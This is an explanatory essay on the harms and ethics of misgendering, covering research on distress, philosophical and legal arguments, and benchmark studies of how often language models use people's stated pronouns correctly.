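Compared with pronoun use mainly with friends, use in either of the two larger circles was associated with fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, more hope about the future, and lower odds of having seriously considered suicide in the past year. When the researchers looked at each setting separately, pronoun use at school was associated with every outcome they measured except suicide attempts.

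Parents who use a child's pronouns probably support the child in other ways, which makes the effect of the pronouns hard to isolate. Earlier research on chosen names has the same problem. *Exposure to Inclusive Language and Well Being at Work Among Transgender Employees* reports that depressive symptoms and suicidal behaviour "decreased" when adolescents could use their chosen name in more settings. That wording suggests a change over time, but Garcia and colleagues describe a finding of this kind as a comparison between young people who could use their names in many settings and others who could use them in few. American laws that restrict chosen pronouns in schools might permit a better test, since researchers could compare the same students before and after, but such laws often arrive together with other measures against transgender people.

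*The time-lagged impact of microaggressions at work on the emotional exhaustion* (2024) reports on transgender and gender-diverse employees over three months. Those who experienced more microaggressions, or everyday slights, later reported more emotional exhaustion. Because the slights came first, exhaustion is less likely to have caused them, although a hostile workplace could have caused both. The study covers many kinds of slights, so misgendering's part in the result is unknown. Support from others affected exhaustion directly but didn't weaken the link between slights and exhaustion, contrary to what minority stress theory predicts.

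Diary studies could get closer still, because they can compare a person's bad days with the same person's ordinary days. In *Qualitative development of the daily identity‐related stress and resilience model*, LGBTQ+ young people in the southeastern United States reported each night whether they had had a negative experience related to their identity in the past 24 hours and, if so, described it. The question covered every kind of identity-related bad experience, and the researchers analysed the descriptions qualitatively, so the study does not estimate the effect of misgendering. To do that, a diary study would need to ask about misgendering separately and measure mood each night.

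A more direct method would be an experiment. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to read a description of themselves with either the right or the wrong pronouns, then ask how they felt. This would capture only brief effects, and deliberately misgendering people to measure the harm raises an ethical problem.

It is reasonable to believe that misgendering upsets most nonbinary people when it happens, because they report this and are well placed to know. The evidence that it causes lasting anxiety or depression is much weaker. The time-lagged study makes some lasting effect more likely, but the size of that effect is too uncertain to quote.

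### When the speaker is a machine

Much of the argument that language models harm people by misgendering them comes from this research. *I'm fully who I am* (2023), which presents two sets of prompts for testing models, starts from oppressive experiences that transgender and nonbinary people have described. It treats these experiences as harms because such stressors correlate with poor mental and physical health. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but the correlation comes from how people treat one another and may not hold when a program writes the words. Sitaram and colleagues likewise measured errors in machine-written summaries, but not how those errors affected the people described.

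*Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* reports a survey of nonbinary people. The researchers asked them whether they could think of areas where language models could produce undesirable outcomes for nonbinary people, and how severe the harm would be. Their answers about social media included wrong pronouns from software that infers gender from names, and moderation systems that flag LGBTQ+ posts at higher rates while missing hateful posts about nonbinary people. These are informed predictions from people with relevant experience, not reports of how anyone felt after a model misgendered them. They date from 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and the question asked only about bad outcomes.

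Researchers could test whether misgendering by a machine harms people in the same way as misgendering by a person. They could give volunteers the same text containing a wrong pronoun, and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI did. Without such results, the best guide is to ask which parts of what people find hurtful about misgendering require a human speaker.

Intent mattered a good deal to the workers in *Burned out by the binary*. One described colleagues who ignored their pronouns just after someone else in the meeting had used them correctly, which "feels less like an accident". Another had a manager who called almost everybody "they", including men and women, but couldn't do it for the one nonbinary employee who kept asking. A language model's wrong pronoun doesn't reveal contempt as a manager's can, so it should hurt less. It may still hurt, because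 the user may take the error as a sign of how little the developer cared, or as a reminder of how the people who wrote the training data would see them.

Anticipation, by contrast, doesn't depend on the other party's intent. Someone who has to check every machine-written draft for a wrong pronoun does much the same work as someone who braces for it in meetings. Correcting the machine is also work, although the user doesn't have to console a chatbot afterwards, which was one of the burdens the interviewees described. But a correction lasts only as long as it stays in the text the model is working from. Unless the product saves it, the user may have to repeat it in the next conversation, like the worker whose team kept changing.

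A machine's error most clearly does the same harm when other people read it. If a meeting summary wrongly calls someone "he" and twenty colleagues receive it, some of them will repeat the word. Those colleagues are then misgendering the person themselves, with whatever effects that normally has, and it hardly matters that a machine made the error first. A wrong pronoun in a private conversation with a chatbot plausibly does the same harm, but the argument rests on an analogy with misgendering by people.

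### Outing, wrong records and worse service

Distress is only one kind of harm, and some others depend less on psychology. One is outing, which means revealing that someone is transgender or nonbinary without their consent. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* warns that language models are likely to do this if they link information about a person across contexts. An assistant with access to a company's old emails and current staff list could put an employee's former name in a new biography. Even the right pronoun can out someone, for example if it is used at work for a transgender woman who is out to her friends but not to her colleagues.

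Many people have reason to keep such information private. The Williams Institute, a research centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, surveyed American workers in 2023. Its *Workplace Experiences of Transgender Employees* (2024) reports that a third of transgender employees were not open with their current supervisor about being LGBTQ, and that 82% had faced discrimination or harassment. Its *Workplace Experiences of Nonbinary Employees* (2024) reports that 59% of nonbinary workers had experienced discrimination or harassment at work.

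Flynn and Smith (2021), in *Interactions between blending and identity concealment*, examined how visibility relates to mistreatment, using the answers that 9,769 nonbinary volunteers gave to a 2015 American survey. Each person's score was the number of yes answers to six questions about mistreatment in the past year, ranging from refusal of service to physical attack and unwanted sexual contact. People who said that others could at least sometimes tell they were transgender averaged 1.75, while those who said others rarely or never could averaged 1.26. The gap was similar between people who at least sometimes told others their gender (1.68) and people who usually let others assume they were a man or a woman (1.33). Some nonbinary people may therefore need to accept the wrong pronoun to stay safe, and software that corrected it would take that choice away from them.

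Flynn and Smith also report that nonbinary people whom others don't recognise as transgender are slightly more distressed, which would fit the idea that constant misrecognition hurts. But this result is unreliable. Their distress scale runs from 0 to 24, so the standard deviation of a large sample can't be above about 12, yet they report 12.2 for the whole sample and 17.1 for one subgroup. Some scores must therefore lie outside the scale, perhaps because codes for missing answers were included in the calculation. The figures on mistreatment show no such problem.

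A wrong word in a document can cause trouble for years, much longer than a spoken slip. One participant in Gaborone disliked the names on their identity document but felt unable to object when people used them, because they were on the document. A transgender woman there said that employers became confused when they saw her identity card, and that she turned to sex work because she couldn't find a job. A machine-written note in a medical or personnel file has less authority than an identity card, but a reader who has never met the person has little reason to doubt it, and a program that later summarises the file will treat its pronouns as correct.

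People also make errors when recording gender. The Gaborone article lists participants 9 and 10 as transgender men in its table of participants, but labels both as transgender women beside their remarks about misgendering.

Research on fairness in computing distinguishes between representational harm, which concerns how a system portrays a group, and allocational harm, which occurs when a system gives a group less of something, such as jobs, money or care. Misgendering is primarily a representational harm, but it can lead to allocational harm. Suppose a program that summarises meetings uses gender to work out who is who. Given a transcript in which Katherine raises an objection and "he" then offers to fix the problem, it treats them as two people. Katherine gets the wrong pronoun and loses credit for the offer.

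Worse service would matter most in health care. *Describing Non-Binary People's Encounters with the Healthcare System* reports 2022 interviews with 21 nonbinary people in Catalonia, in which names and pronouns were a central theme. Participants described feeling invisible, vulnerable and marginalised in health services. In the Gaborone study, participants avoided health care because of stigma. If a clinic's note-taking software kept writing the wrong pronouns, some patients might stay away or tell the doctor less. This is an inference, because both studies are about health services and their staff, and neither tested software.

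### One default, many people

An error rate of 2% could mean that everybody gets a wrong pronoun one time in fifty, which would be a nuisance. It could also mean that one person in fifty gets a wrong pronoun every time, as could happen if a model always chose pronouns by first name. Language models are closer to the second case, because their errors tend to depend on something about the person.

Human speakers' errors are less consistent than a model's. A colleague who forgets someone's pronouns one day may remember them the next, and others in the room may get them right. A worker can also avoid a particular colleague, as one in *Burned out by the binary* did with a man in another department who insisted on "she", but can't avoid software that their employer requires. Because many companies build products on the same few models, a person may meet the same error in meeting notes, a letter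 from the bank and a customer service chat.

In the Canadian survey, the only difference in anxiety that remained after adjustment was between people misgendered daily and those misgendered weekly or monthly. A tool that someone uses every working day could move that person from weekly or monthly misgendering to daily. The difference was small and its cause is uncertain, so it is a reason to be concerned about defaults but does not measure their harm.

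One advantage of a shared default is that a developer can fix it for everyone at once, while human speakers each have to learn separately. But the developer has to find out about the error first, and people often let misgendering pass. Only 13% of the nonbinary participants in Canada corrected others most or all of the time. If they are equally reluctant to report software, a company that relies on complaints will hear about only a small fraction of its errors.

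## Whether a system ought to follow a person's stated gender

The evidence that misgendering causes lasting harm is uncertain, but much of the moral argument against misgendering does not depend on that evidence. *What is the wrong of misgendering?*, an essay on the philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, separates the distress that misgendering causes from the harder question of what it means to treat someone as having a gender. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about that question. Researchers who test language models mostly assume that models should get people's gender right. Subramonian and colleagues, for instance, call respecting a person's social gender "an important social norm".

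### The argument for a duty

Kapusta (2016), in *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, distinguishes psychological, moral and political harms to transgender people. The psychological harm comes from repeated slights. Part of the moral harm is that a transgender woman whom others keep classifying as a man has no say in how society understands her gender, and she may lack the words to make her experience intelligible. Being misclassified can also erode her self-respect, meaning her sense that her plans for life are worthwhile. The political harm comes from institutions. A transgender woman whose driving licence lists her as male has to keep explaining herself to police officers and insurers, and risks abuse when she does.

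Dembroff and Wodak (2018), in *He/She/They/Ze*, start from a public case. In 2015 Mark Latham, a former leader of the Australian Labor Party, called Catherine McGregor, a senior military officer and transgender woman, "he". They give four reasons why this wronged her. It expressed disrespect for her and for other transgender women. It implied that others may keep her out of women's spaces and groups. It made her conduct harder to interpret, because people interpret what someone does partly by the norms for that person's gender. It also reinforced the thinking behind these problems, which is why even muttering "he" in private would have been bad, though much less so. They argue that enough of these reasons apply to calling a nonbinary person "he" or "she" to make that wrong too.

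McNamarah's law review article *Misgendering* (2021) compares misgendering with older slights that demean people with ordinary words, as when a police officer calls a middle-aged Black man "boy" or a patient insists on calling Dr. Brown "Lisa". The comparison responds to the common objection that "he" is an ordinary word and not an insult. It is convincing for deliberate misgendering but less so for a slip of the tongue.

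These arguments together rest on three premises:

- Words that contradict a person's gender identity wrong that person.
- Speakers can avoid such words at little cost.
- Speakers have no right or duty that normally outweighs the wrong.

Dembroff and Wodak make the premise about burden easier to defend by narrowing the duty. LGBTQ+ organisations often hold that people should affirm one another's gender by using the matching pronoun. Dembroff and Wodak require only that speakers not deny it. On their view, someone who calls McGregor "Catherine" or "Group Captain" has said nothing about her gender and done nothing wrong. Similarly, English pronouns don't affirm anyone's religion, and that doesn't wrong believers.

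### Whether pronouns report sex

The main philosophical objection is that "he" and "she" indicate a person's sex, so a speaker can use them correctly while contradicting the person's gender identity. Byrne (2023), in *Pronoun Problems*, defends this account with examples about animals. Someone who says "She is in the field" about a horse will correct the pronoun on learning that the horse is a stallion. Negating the sentence does not remove the information about sex. "It is false that she is in the field" still conveys that the animal is female, just as "Dr. Ampleforth isn't at the door" still conveys that Ampleforth is a doctor. Philosophers call this conventional implicature, meaning information that a word conveys by convention in addition to what the sentence asserts.

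Byrne applies the account to Tom, an imaginary transgender man who has had surgery, takes testosterone and lives as a man. In Byrne's view, Tom has not changed sex, so "she" conveys nothing false about him. Byrne still thinks Tom's colleagues should use "he", which Byrne calls Tom's courtesy pronoun, because calling him "she" at work would be cruel and would invade his privacy. The disagreement is about other settings, such as a private conversation between two close friends who know Tom's history and are discussing what testosterone might do to his health. Byrne argues that "she" would not wrong Tom there, because it reveals no secret and humiliates nobody.

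The same reasoning answers the claims about McGregor. On disrespect, Byrne says that there is no shame in being female, so conveying Tom's sex need not insult him. Tom's sex does not determine which bathroom he may use, so a pronoun that indicates his sex can't determine it either. What people call Tom also does not determine whether a norm of behaviour applies to him.

The strength of these answers depends on whether pronouns convey only sex. Tom's colleagues call him "he" because of how he looks and lives, and most of them know nothing about his sex at birth. Their usage fits the view that pronouns follow social role about as well as it fits Byrne's. Byrne allows that usage may be changing, but points out that opponents of transgender women in women's sport tend to call these women "he" by instinct, and that critics rarely accuse the opponents of bad English. This suggests that English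 speakers now differ over what the words convey. If so, a speaker can't rely on "she" to convey only Tom's sex, and many listeners will hear a denial that he is a man.

Even when sex is relevant, speakers have other ways to mention it. Kapusta imagines Laura, a transgender woman whose doctor calls her a "man" during a prostate examination. Laura objects on ethical grounds and doesn't dispute that she has a prostate. The doctor can respect her objection by choosing other terms, without giving up any medical fact. Byrne accepts that Tom's friends could likewise say "He is female", though the wording is somewhat awkward.

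Byrne's examples of the burden on speakers are harder to answer. The writer Christine Benvenuto's spouse announced a transition after more than twenty years of marriage, and Benvenuto could not think of her spouse as anything but "he". Maria MacLachlan was giving evidence against a transgender woman who had assaulted her when the judge told her to say "she" or "the defendant". MacLachlan was nervous and kept reverting to "he", and the judge reportedly gave her "bad grace" as one reason for denying her compensation. Guidance for judges in England and Wales now recognises that victims may need to describe an attacker as they experienced that person. These are good reasons to excuse particular people, but they don't show that misgendering is harmless.

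Dembroff and Wodak base the duty on people's reasons for preferring a pronoun, not on the preferences themselves. One of their examples is the nonbinary rapper Angel Haze. Byrne quotes a 2016 interview in which Haze complained that "they" sounded like four people and said that "him" or "her" made no difference. Dembroff and Wodak's view also implies that writing "her" about Haze would be wrong, which is hard to believe. A duty to follow what people say they want avoids this problem.

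### Dropping "he" and "she" for everyone

Dembroff and Wodak also defend the more radical claim that nobody should use gendered pronouns for anyone. If English kept "he" and "she" and added one pronoun for all nonbinary people, men and women would each have their own pronoun while everybody else shared one. If it added a pronoun for each identity, speakers would have to learn dozens (New York City recognises 31 gender identities) and would constantly make mistakes. Gendered pronouns can also make it hard to keep personal information private. A gay man who mentions his partner and is asked "Is she coming too?" has to come out or mislead the person asking. Finally, they argue that such pronouns encourage the belief that men and women differ in their essential nature, though Byrne notes that Dembroff and Wodak themselves call the evidence for this inconclusive.

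The writer Julia Serano, a transgender woman who goes by "she", objects that people use neutral pronouns for transgender people but never for anyone else, which treats transgender people as a separate gender. Dembroff and Wodak agree that this is a problem for now. They recommend using neutral pronouns first for people who are not vulnerable to misgendering, and accept that "she" may currently be the right choice for a transgender woman. Scientific American's *We Should All Use They/Them Pronouns ... Eventually* takes a similar position, comparing universal "they" to airport security staff saying "thank you" to every passenger without "sir" or "ma'am". It says that the long-term goal of universal "they" does not permit anyone to refuse a pronoun a person has asked for.

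Byrne considers the whole project unrealistic. In 2019, even the successful Swedish pronoun *hen* appeared in the press only once for every 122 uses of gendered pronouns.

### Free speech

The strongest objection to *requiring* people to use particular pronouns is that it can force them to say what they believe is false. Byrne argues by analogy that the law should not make someone who agrees that Ampleforth is at the door add that Ampleforth is a doctor. New York City's guidance is an example of a pronoun requirement. It tells employers to use the pronouns a person states, including "ze" and "hir", and as written it covers conversations when that person is absent.

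In the United States this argument has reached the courts through the First Amendment, which limits how far public bodies can punish or compel speech. *Misunderstanding Meriwether* (Soucek and Chen, 2023) describes the best-known case. Nicholas Meriwether, a philosophy professor at a public university in Ohio, addressed his students as "Mr." or "Ms." In 2018 he used male titles for a transgender woman, although she had told him she was a woman. The university told him to use female titles for her or to drop titles for the whole class. He offered to call her by her surname alone and keep titles for everyone else, and later to use her pronouns if his syllabus could say that he did so under compulsion. The university rejected both offers and reprimanded him, and he sued.

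In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed Meriwether's claim to proceed. The judges reasoned that titles and pronouns carry a message on a contested public question, so the Constitution can protect a professor's choice of them in class. Soucek and Chen show that the court could not have decided that professors have a right to misgender students, though many commentators read the ruling that way. The right depends on weighing the value of the speech against the disruption it causes, and at that early stage the court had only Meriwether's account of the facts. At most, the ruling protects a professor whose choice of pronouns disrupts nothing and breaks no anti-discrimination law.

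In November 2025 the same court voted ten to seven to temporarily bar an Ohio school district from punishing pupils who misgender classmates because they honestly believe that people cannot change gender. *Defending Education v. Olentangy Local School District Board of Education* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment on the case, explains that the majority found no evidence of disruption and said these pupils had "no practical alternative short of expressing a viewpoint" they might reject. The dissenting judges thought the school had reasonably predicted disruption, and the comment criticises the majority for demanding more proof than earlier cases required.

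The claim that pupils have no alternative is doubtful, since they can use a classmate's name. But avoiding pronouns for only one classmate would be conspicuous. Meriwether's offer to call one student by surname alone had the same problem.

McNamarah gives three replies to the free-speech objection to rules against misgendering at work: the rules target harassment, the state has a compelling interest in preventing discrimination, and having to use a pronoun doesn't force anyone to express an ideological message. The third reply is the weakest. If calling a transgender woman "he" conveys that she is not a woman, then calling her "she" presumably conveys a message too. The first reply is stronger because it applies even if pronouns do carry a message.

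### What changes when the speaker is a product

Meriwether believes that God fixes each person's sex at conception, and he will not affirm what he thinks is untrue. A language model has no religious belief to protect. Its developer may claim a right to decide what the model writes, but that right would equally protect a developer who chose to use people's stated pronouns.

Users do have convictions, so what the model should do depends on whose words it is producing. A program that fixes the spelling in Meriwether's essay should keep the pronouns he wrote, as it would in a quotation. In a summary or an answer, where the wording is the model's own, it should use the pronouns of the person it describes. If a user asks for new text that deliberately misgenders a colleague, a developer can have the model refuse for the same reason it would refuse to help with other bullying.

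The premise about the burden on the speaker is easier to defend when the speaker is a model, because a model has no twenty-year habit of calling a spouse "he" and no memory of an assault. The objection that nobody could learn dozens of pronouns is also much weaker, because software can store the forms a person has given, although people reading its output still have to understand them.

A model's wrong pronoun can do harm even with no contempt behind it. It can imply that a woman doesn't belong in women's spaces, and it reinforces that way of thinking among far more readers than one politician's remark would.

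The most serious remaining objection is that following stated pronouns can be inaccurate. If "he" conveys that someone is male, a model that calls Tom "he" misinforms every reader who understands the word as Byrne does. People make allowances for courtesy in conversation, but they expect a reference tool to be correct. Ignoring stated pronouns would not solve this, because a model summarising an email about Katherine, who goes by "he", usually has no record of Katherine's sex, so "she" would be a guess. Where sex matters, the model can state it directly, which avoids misleading readers whatever they think pronouns mean: "Tom, a transgender man, asked whether he could still become pregnant."

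For English, a better rule than writing "they" about everyone is to use a person's stated pronouns when they are known and neutral wording when they are not. A developer whose millions of users disagree about whether to follow stated gender might choose "they" for everyone in order to stay neutral. This would treat everyone alike, but it would override the stated wishes of most people, who go by "he" or "she". And as long as other writers keep using gendered pronouns, some readers will take "they" to mean that a person is nonbinary. Under the better rule, people who reject the idea of gender identity would sometimes read pronouns they dislike, but they would not have to write them.

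Some of the general rules that developers publish for their models' behaviour bear on this question. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and disregard a deploying company's instructions to demean users in ways they would not want. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, OpenAI's models should take an objective point of view by default. None of these three principles mentions pronouns. The rule against demeaning users would plausibly cover an instruction to misgender a transgender customer, but it does little for the people users write about, to whom gendered pronouns in English mostly refer. The preference for neutral terms gives no clear answer, because each side of the dispute regards the other's pronoun as the loaded one.

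### Misgendering someone to prevent a nuclear war

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked whether it would be right to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a former Olympic champion and transgender woman, if that were the only way to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Gemini answered that it would not, and screenshots of the reply spread widely. The answer is absurd, because a nuclear war would kill millions of people, including many transgender people.

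Gemini's reply treated a claim about what is normally wrong as a claim about what is always wrong. Calling misgendering wrong means there is a moral reason against it, which is usually decisive, but other reasons could still outweigh it. Breaking a promise is wrong too, but a doctor should miss a lunch appointment to save a patient's life, and should still apologise to the friend left waiting. Dembroff and Wodak explicitly allow that other moral reasons can outweigh the duties they defend, and Byrne expects those duties to give way if someone would otherwise be shot. Dembroff and Wodak can therefore say that one should misgender Jenner to stop the war without weakening their case for the duty in ordinary life.

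The example also doesn't show how serious misgendering is, because almost any duty can be broken to prevent a nuclear war. Smaller conflicts are more informative. Suppose a transgender man goes missing and the police ask a model to draft an appeal for witnesses, some of whom know him only by his former name. The appeal should include that name if it could help to find him, but a model with an absolute rule against former names would leave it out. The appeal can still call him "he", since calling him "she" throughout, as a model with no rule at all might do, wouldn't help anyone.

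The US executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025, cites the nuclear example, without naming the model, as a case of ideology distorting AI output. The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and it objects to incorporating concepts such as "transgenderism" into models. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these requirements into contracts, and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

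The example shows that a chatbot answered a moral question badly. It is a separate question whether using someone's stated pronouns in a summary is a distortion, and the answer depends on what pronouns convey. The order contains no rule on pronouns. It makes an exception for ideological judgments that the user has prompted or can readily see, so a supplier could argue that a model may repeat the pronouns in a document the user provides. A cautious supplier might instead have its model avoid gendered pronouns altogether, even for the many people who want them.

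### Systems that demand a gender

Some systems ask people for their gender and accept only two answers. SNCF Connect, which sells French train tickets online, required customers to choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame". Mousse, a French association that fights discrimination against LGBTQ+ people, complained to the data protection authority. The authority closed the complaint, and the dispute eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.

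In January 2025 the Court ruled that a company does not need a customer's title to sell a train ticket, because it can address customers with a polite phrase that does not depend on gender. EU data protection law requires a legal basis for collecting personal data, such as necessity for a contract. Some night trains have compartments reserved for women, but the Court held that this could not justify asking every passenger for a title. The company also could not rely on its commercial interests if it had not told customers what those interests were, or if the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity outweighed them.

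The ruling limits what data companies may collect and does not cover which pronouns a chatbot should use. But like Dembroff and Wodak's narrower duty, it supports designing a system to address people without mentioning their gender when the system has no need to know it.

Health care is harder, because a patient's sex can affect how a laboratory interprets a result. The Advocate's *A nonbinary patient needed bloodwork. Lab staff demanded a gender they weren’t* (2026) reports a British Columbia Human Rights Tribunal ruling that the laboratory company LifeLabs and a subsidiary discriminated against three transgender and nonbinary patients in 2019. Staff told one of them, Noa Moses, to choose a male or female marker, and questioned Moses about gender near a waiting area where other patients could overhear. When staff could not reach Moses's doctor, they refused to draw blood until Moses chose.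 Another of the patients, Devan Snow, described a similar conversation within earshot of others, after which the company kept Snow's sex assigned at birth on file. The tribunal awarded the three a combined 32,000 Canadian dollars for injury to their dignity, feelings and self-respect, plus compensation for lost wages and the cost of expert evidence.

Forcing patients to choose a gender marker doesn't give the laboratory reliable medical information. Normal haemoglobin levels, for example, differ between men and women and change with testosterone treatment. A nonbinary patient who picks a marker just to get the test done has not told the laboratory which hormones they take. A form could ask about hormones or anatomy where a test requires it, and ask separately how the patient wants staff to address them.

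## How often models misgender people in English

In July 2025, the best chatbots in one test used people's stated pronouns correctly about 97% of the time in short texts about a single person. Models do worse when a text also mentions somebody else, and they often assign a gender to a person whose gender the text doesn't specify. Scores also depend on the scoring method, because the two usual methods often disagree.

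### Two ways to score a model

MISGENDERED, which Hossain and colleagues published in 2023, is a template test made up of fixed sentences with slots for a name and a pronoun. One item begins "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyrs", describes Aamari as stoic, and ends with "___ rarely showed any emotion", which the model should complete with "Xe".

Researchers can score a model on this item by comparing probabilities. They:

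1. fill the gap with each candidate pronoun in the same grammatical form ("He", "She", "They", "Xe" and so on)
2. compute the probability that the model assigns to each completed text
3. take the pronoun in the most probable text as the model's answer
4. count the answer as correct if it is "Xe".

For the second step, Subramonian and colleagues use perplexity, a number that falls as a text becomes more probable. For a text of *n* tokens,

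perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) × sum of log P(token | all the text before it) )

Dividing by *n* makes texts of different lengths comparable. This matters because a model may split a neopronoun into several tokens but use only one for "he".

The other method is to check the pronouns the model writes. Researchers cut the item off just before the gap and let the model continue. Subramonian and colleagues generated five continuations of 50 tokens for each item. A program then found the first pronoun in each continuation and checked whether it belonged to the "xe" set. If a continuation contained no pronoun, the program counted it as correct.

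This scoring rule comes from TANGO, a set of prompts in *I'm fully who I am* (2023). Each prompt uses a person's pronouns in a sentence without announcing them, and the model continues the text. After a prompt introduced an actor called Jaime as "they", a small Llama model continued, "In 2017, she played the role of the main character".

A model can pass by one method and fail by the other. Suppose that at the gap a model gives "xe" a probability of 0.3, "they" 0.2 and "he" 0.1, and spreads the rest over words that aren't pronouns. If we ignore the words after the gap, "xe" wins the comparison and the model passes. But when the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, half the pronouns it writes there will be wrong. In general, if *p*\* is the winning pronoun, the chance that a pronoun written at the gap will differ from it is

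1 − P(*p*\*) / (sum of P(*p*) over all candidate pronouns)

which is zero only if the model gives every other pronoun no probability at all.

### Scores in 2023 and 2025

Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities that 19 models assigned to pronouns from eleven sets, using 500 first names. On average, the models chose correctly 76% of the time for people who go by "he" or "she", 34% for "they" and 8% for neopronouns. (Tang and colleagues quote 31% for "they" from the same study.) Picking at random from the eleven would be right 9% of the time, slightly more often than the models were on neopronouns. The models tended to pick common pronouns even right after a statement that the person used a rare one. In five sentences about Aamari, the model GPT-J chose "he", "her", "their", "his" and "xemself", of which only the last was correct.

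Models varied widely around these averages. On "they", the smallest model in the OPT family scored 21% and the largest 94%, while GPT-J, about the same size as the largest OPT model, scored 33%. Some models could therefore already handle singular "they" in 2023.

Accuracy on neopronouns also depended on the wording of the statement. It was 5% when the statement gave two forms, as in "xe/xem", and 9% when it gave all five. People usually state only two forms, which leaves a model to work out the others. Putting solved examples in the prompt helped much more. With 20 examples, LLaMA-7B's accuracy on neopronouns rose from 16% to 65%. But two examples lowered the largest OPT model's accuracy on "they" from 94% to 69%.

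Tang and colleagues reran the test in July 2025 on five newer models. Without any solved examples, GPT-4o averaged 96.7% correct and Claude Sonnet 4 96.9%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the eleven pronoun sets.

| Pronoun set | 2023 average | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 75 | 96 | 90 | 87 | 21 |
| she | 76 | 95 | 94 | 86 | 16 |
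| they | 34 | 98 | 99 | 94 | 24 |
| xe | 14 | 96 | 100 | 72 | 47 |
| thon | 18 | 96 | 100 | 79 | 70 |
| co | 2 | 98 | 99 | 75 | 50 |
| vi | 1 | 95 | 93 | 66 | 1 |

The improvement is large, but the results from the two years are not strictly comparable. The 2023 models had at most about 7 billion parameters and none was a chatbot, although Tang and colleagues write that the earlier study included ChatGPT. The 2025 figures are also dated, because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as their leading models.

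The 97% average also gives all eleven pronoun sets equal weight, and eight of them are neopronouns. For "he" and "she", which most people use, Claude averaged only 92%. In 2023, models did best on these two pronouns, but Claude did worse on them than on "they" and most neopronouns.

Names may explain this. In the original test, one name in five was typically female. If the rerun used the same mix, and all of Claude's errors on "he" involved those names, then Claude got the pronoun wrong about half the time for people like Katherine, who goes by "he". Tang and colleagues don't break these scores down by name, so they can't confirm this explanation, but another of their experiments is consistent with it. They asked models to choose whether a person was male, female or nonbinary, based on a sentence containing the person's name and pronoun. For people who went by "he", Claude chose "male" 98.5%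 of the time when the name was typically male and 42% when it was typically female. GPT-4o chose "male" at least 98% of the time in both cases.

That experiment's scoring is questionable, because pronouns don't determine a person's gender identity. If someone called Abigail goes by "he", "nonbinary" is a reasonable guess. Still, only the type of name differed between the two conditions, so the name considerably influenced Claude's answers.

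DeepSeek-V3's scores need a different explanation, since a model that misgenders people because of what is common in its training data should do best on "he". DeepSeek-V3 got "he" right 21% of the time and the rare pronoun "thon" 70% of the time. When Tang and colleagues added solved examples to the prompt, its overall average rose from 28% to 88.5%, and its score on "they" reached 99.7%. A few examples are unlikely to have removed a deep-seated bias, but they could easily have shown the model what kind of answer to give.

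DeepSeek-V3 may often have chosen the right pronoun set but the wrong form, such as "him" where the sentence needs "his". It did best on "thon" and "co", the only two sets in the test with identical subject and object forms. Its 47% on "xe", whose five forms all differ, fits this explanation less well. Whatever the cause, its 21% on "he" doesn't mean that DeepSeek-V3 would misgender four in five men in ordinary use.

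### Why a stated pronoun can still lose

A person's name can outweigh a stated pronoun, and in the 2023 test this happened more with "he" than with "she". The models chose "he" correctly 92% of the time for people with typically male names and 35% of the time for people with typically female ones. Their accuracy on "they" was about 28% with either kind of gendered name and 38% with unisex names. They did best on neopronouns with names that rarely appear near "he" or "she" in ordinary text, such as Freedom, Harvest and Germany. Katherine was among the ten names with the lowest scores.

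Neopronouns have a further disadvantage because models split them into several tokens, the units that make up a model's vocabulary. Many developers build this vocabulary with byte pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a large body of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words such as "she" end up as single tokens, while a rare word such as "xyr" may remain in two or three fragments because its letters seldom occur together.

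Subramonian and colleagues call this overfragmentation, citing 2024 work by Ovalle and colleagues. The fragments also occur in many unrelated words, and the model learns about them mostly from those words. Fragmentation also makes the pronoun harder to write, because the model has to produce several tokens correctly in a row. But the problem can't be insurmountable, since GPT-4o scored above 95% on every neopronoun in the test. A sufficiently capable model can copy the forms once they have appeared in a text.

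Models make more pronoun errors when a text mentions a second person. RUFF, a 2024 test by Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, has more than five million items. An item might use "they" for a technician, then "she" for a customer, and then leave a gap for the technician's pronoun. Adding one sentence about the customer lowered the models' accuracy by 34%, although people make virtually no errors on such items. *GRUFF* found the same weakness in German. Each text in MISGENDERED is about one person, so a high score there doesn't show that a model can use the right pronoun for each of two people.

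Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for the cause inside ten openly available models. They considered three mechanisms:

- **binding**, in which the model links the technician to the pronoun that the text gives for the technician
- **recency**, in which it repeats the last pronoun in the text
- **stereotype**, in which it uses the pronoun that usually goes with the job.

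In the example above, binding leads to "they", recency to "she" and stereotype to "he". To test for a mechanism, the researchers ran a model on two texts for which that mechanism would give different answers. They copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other and checked whether the answer changed as it would if the model used that mechanism. They found all three mechanisms in each of the six models they tested this way.

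They then tried to predict how each model divides its probability among "he", "she" and "they" by adding up three influences. For a candidate pronoun *a*,

score(*a*) = *w*₁ (if *a* is the stated pronoun) + *w*₂ (if *a* is the most recent one) + *w*₃ (if *a* is the stereotypical one)

where each weight *w* counts only if its condition holds. The predictions matched the models' actual probabilities closely, with similarities of 0.915 to 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out binding hardly changed the match, while leaving out both recency and stereotype usually made it noticeably worse. Trinley and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on recency and stereotype.

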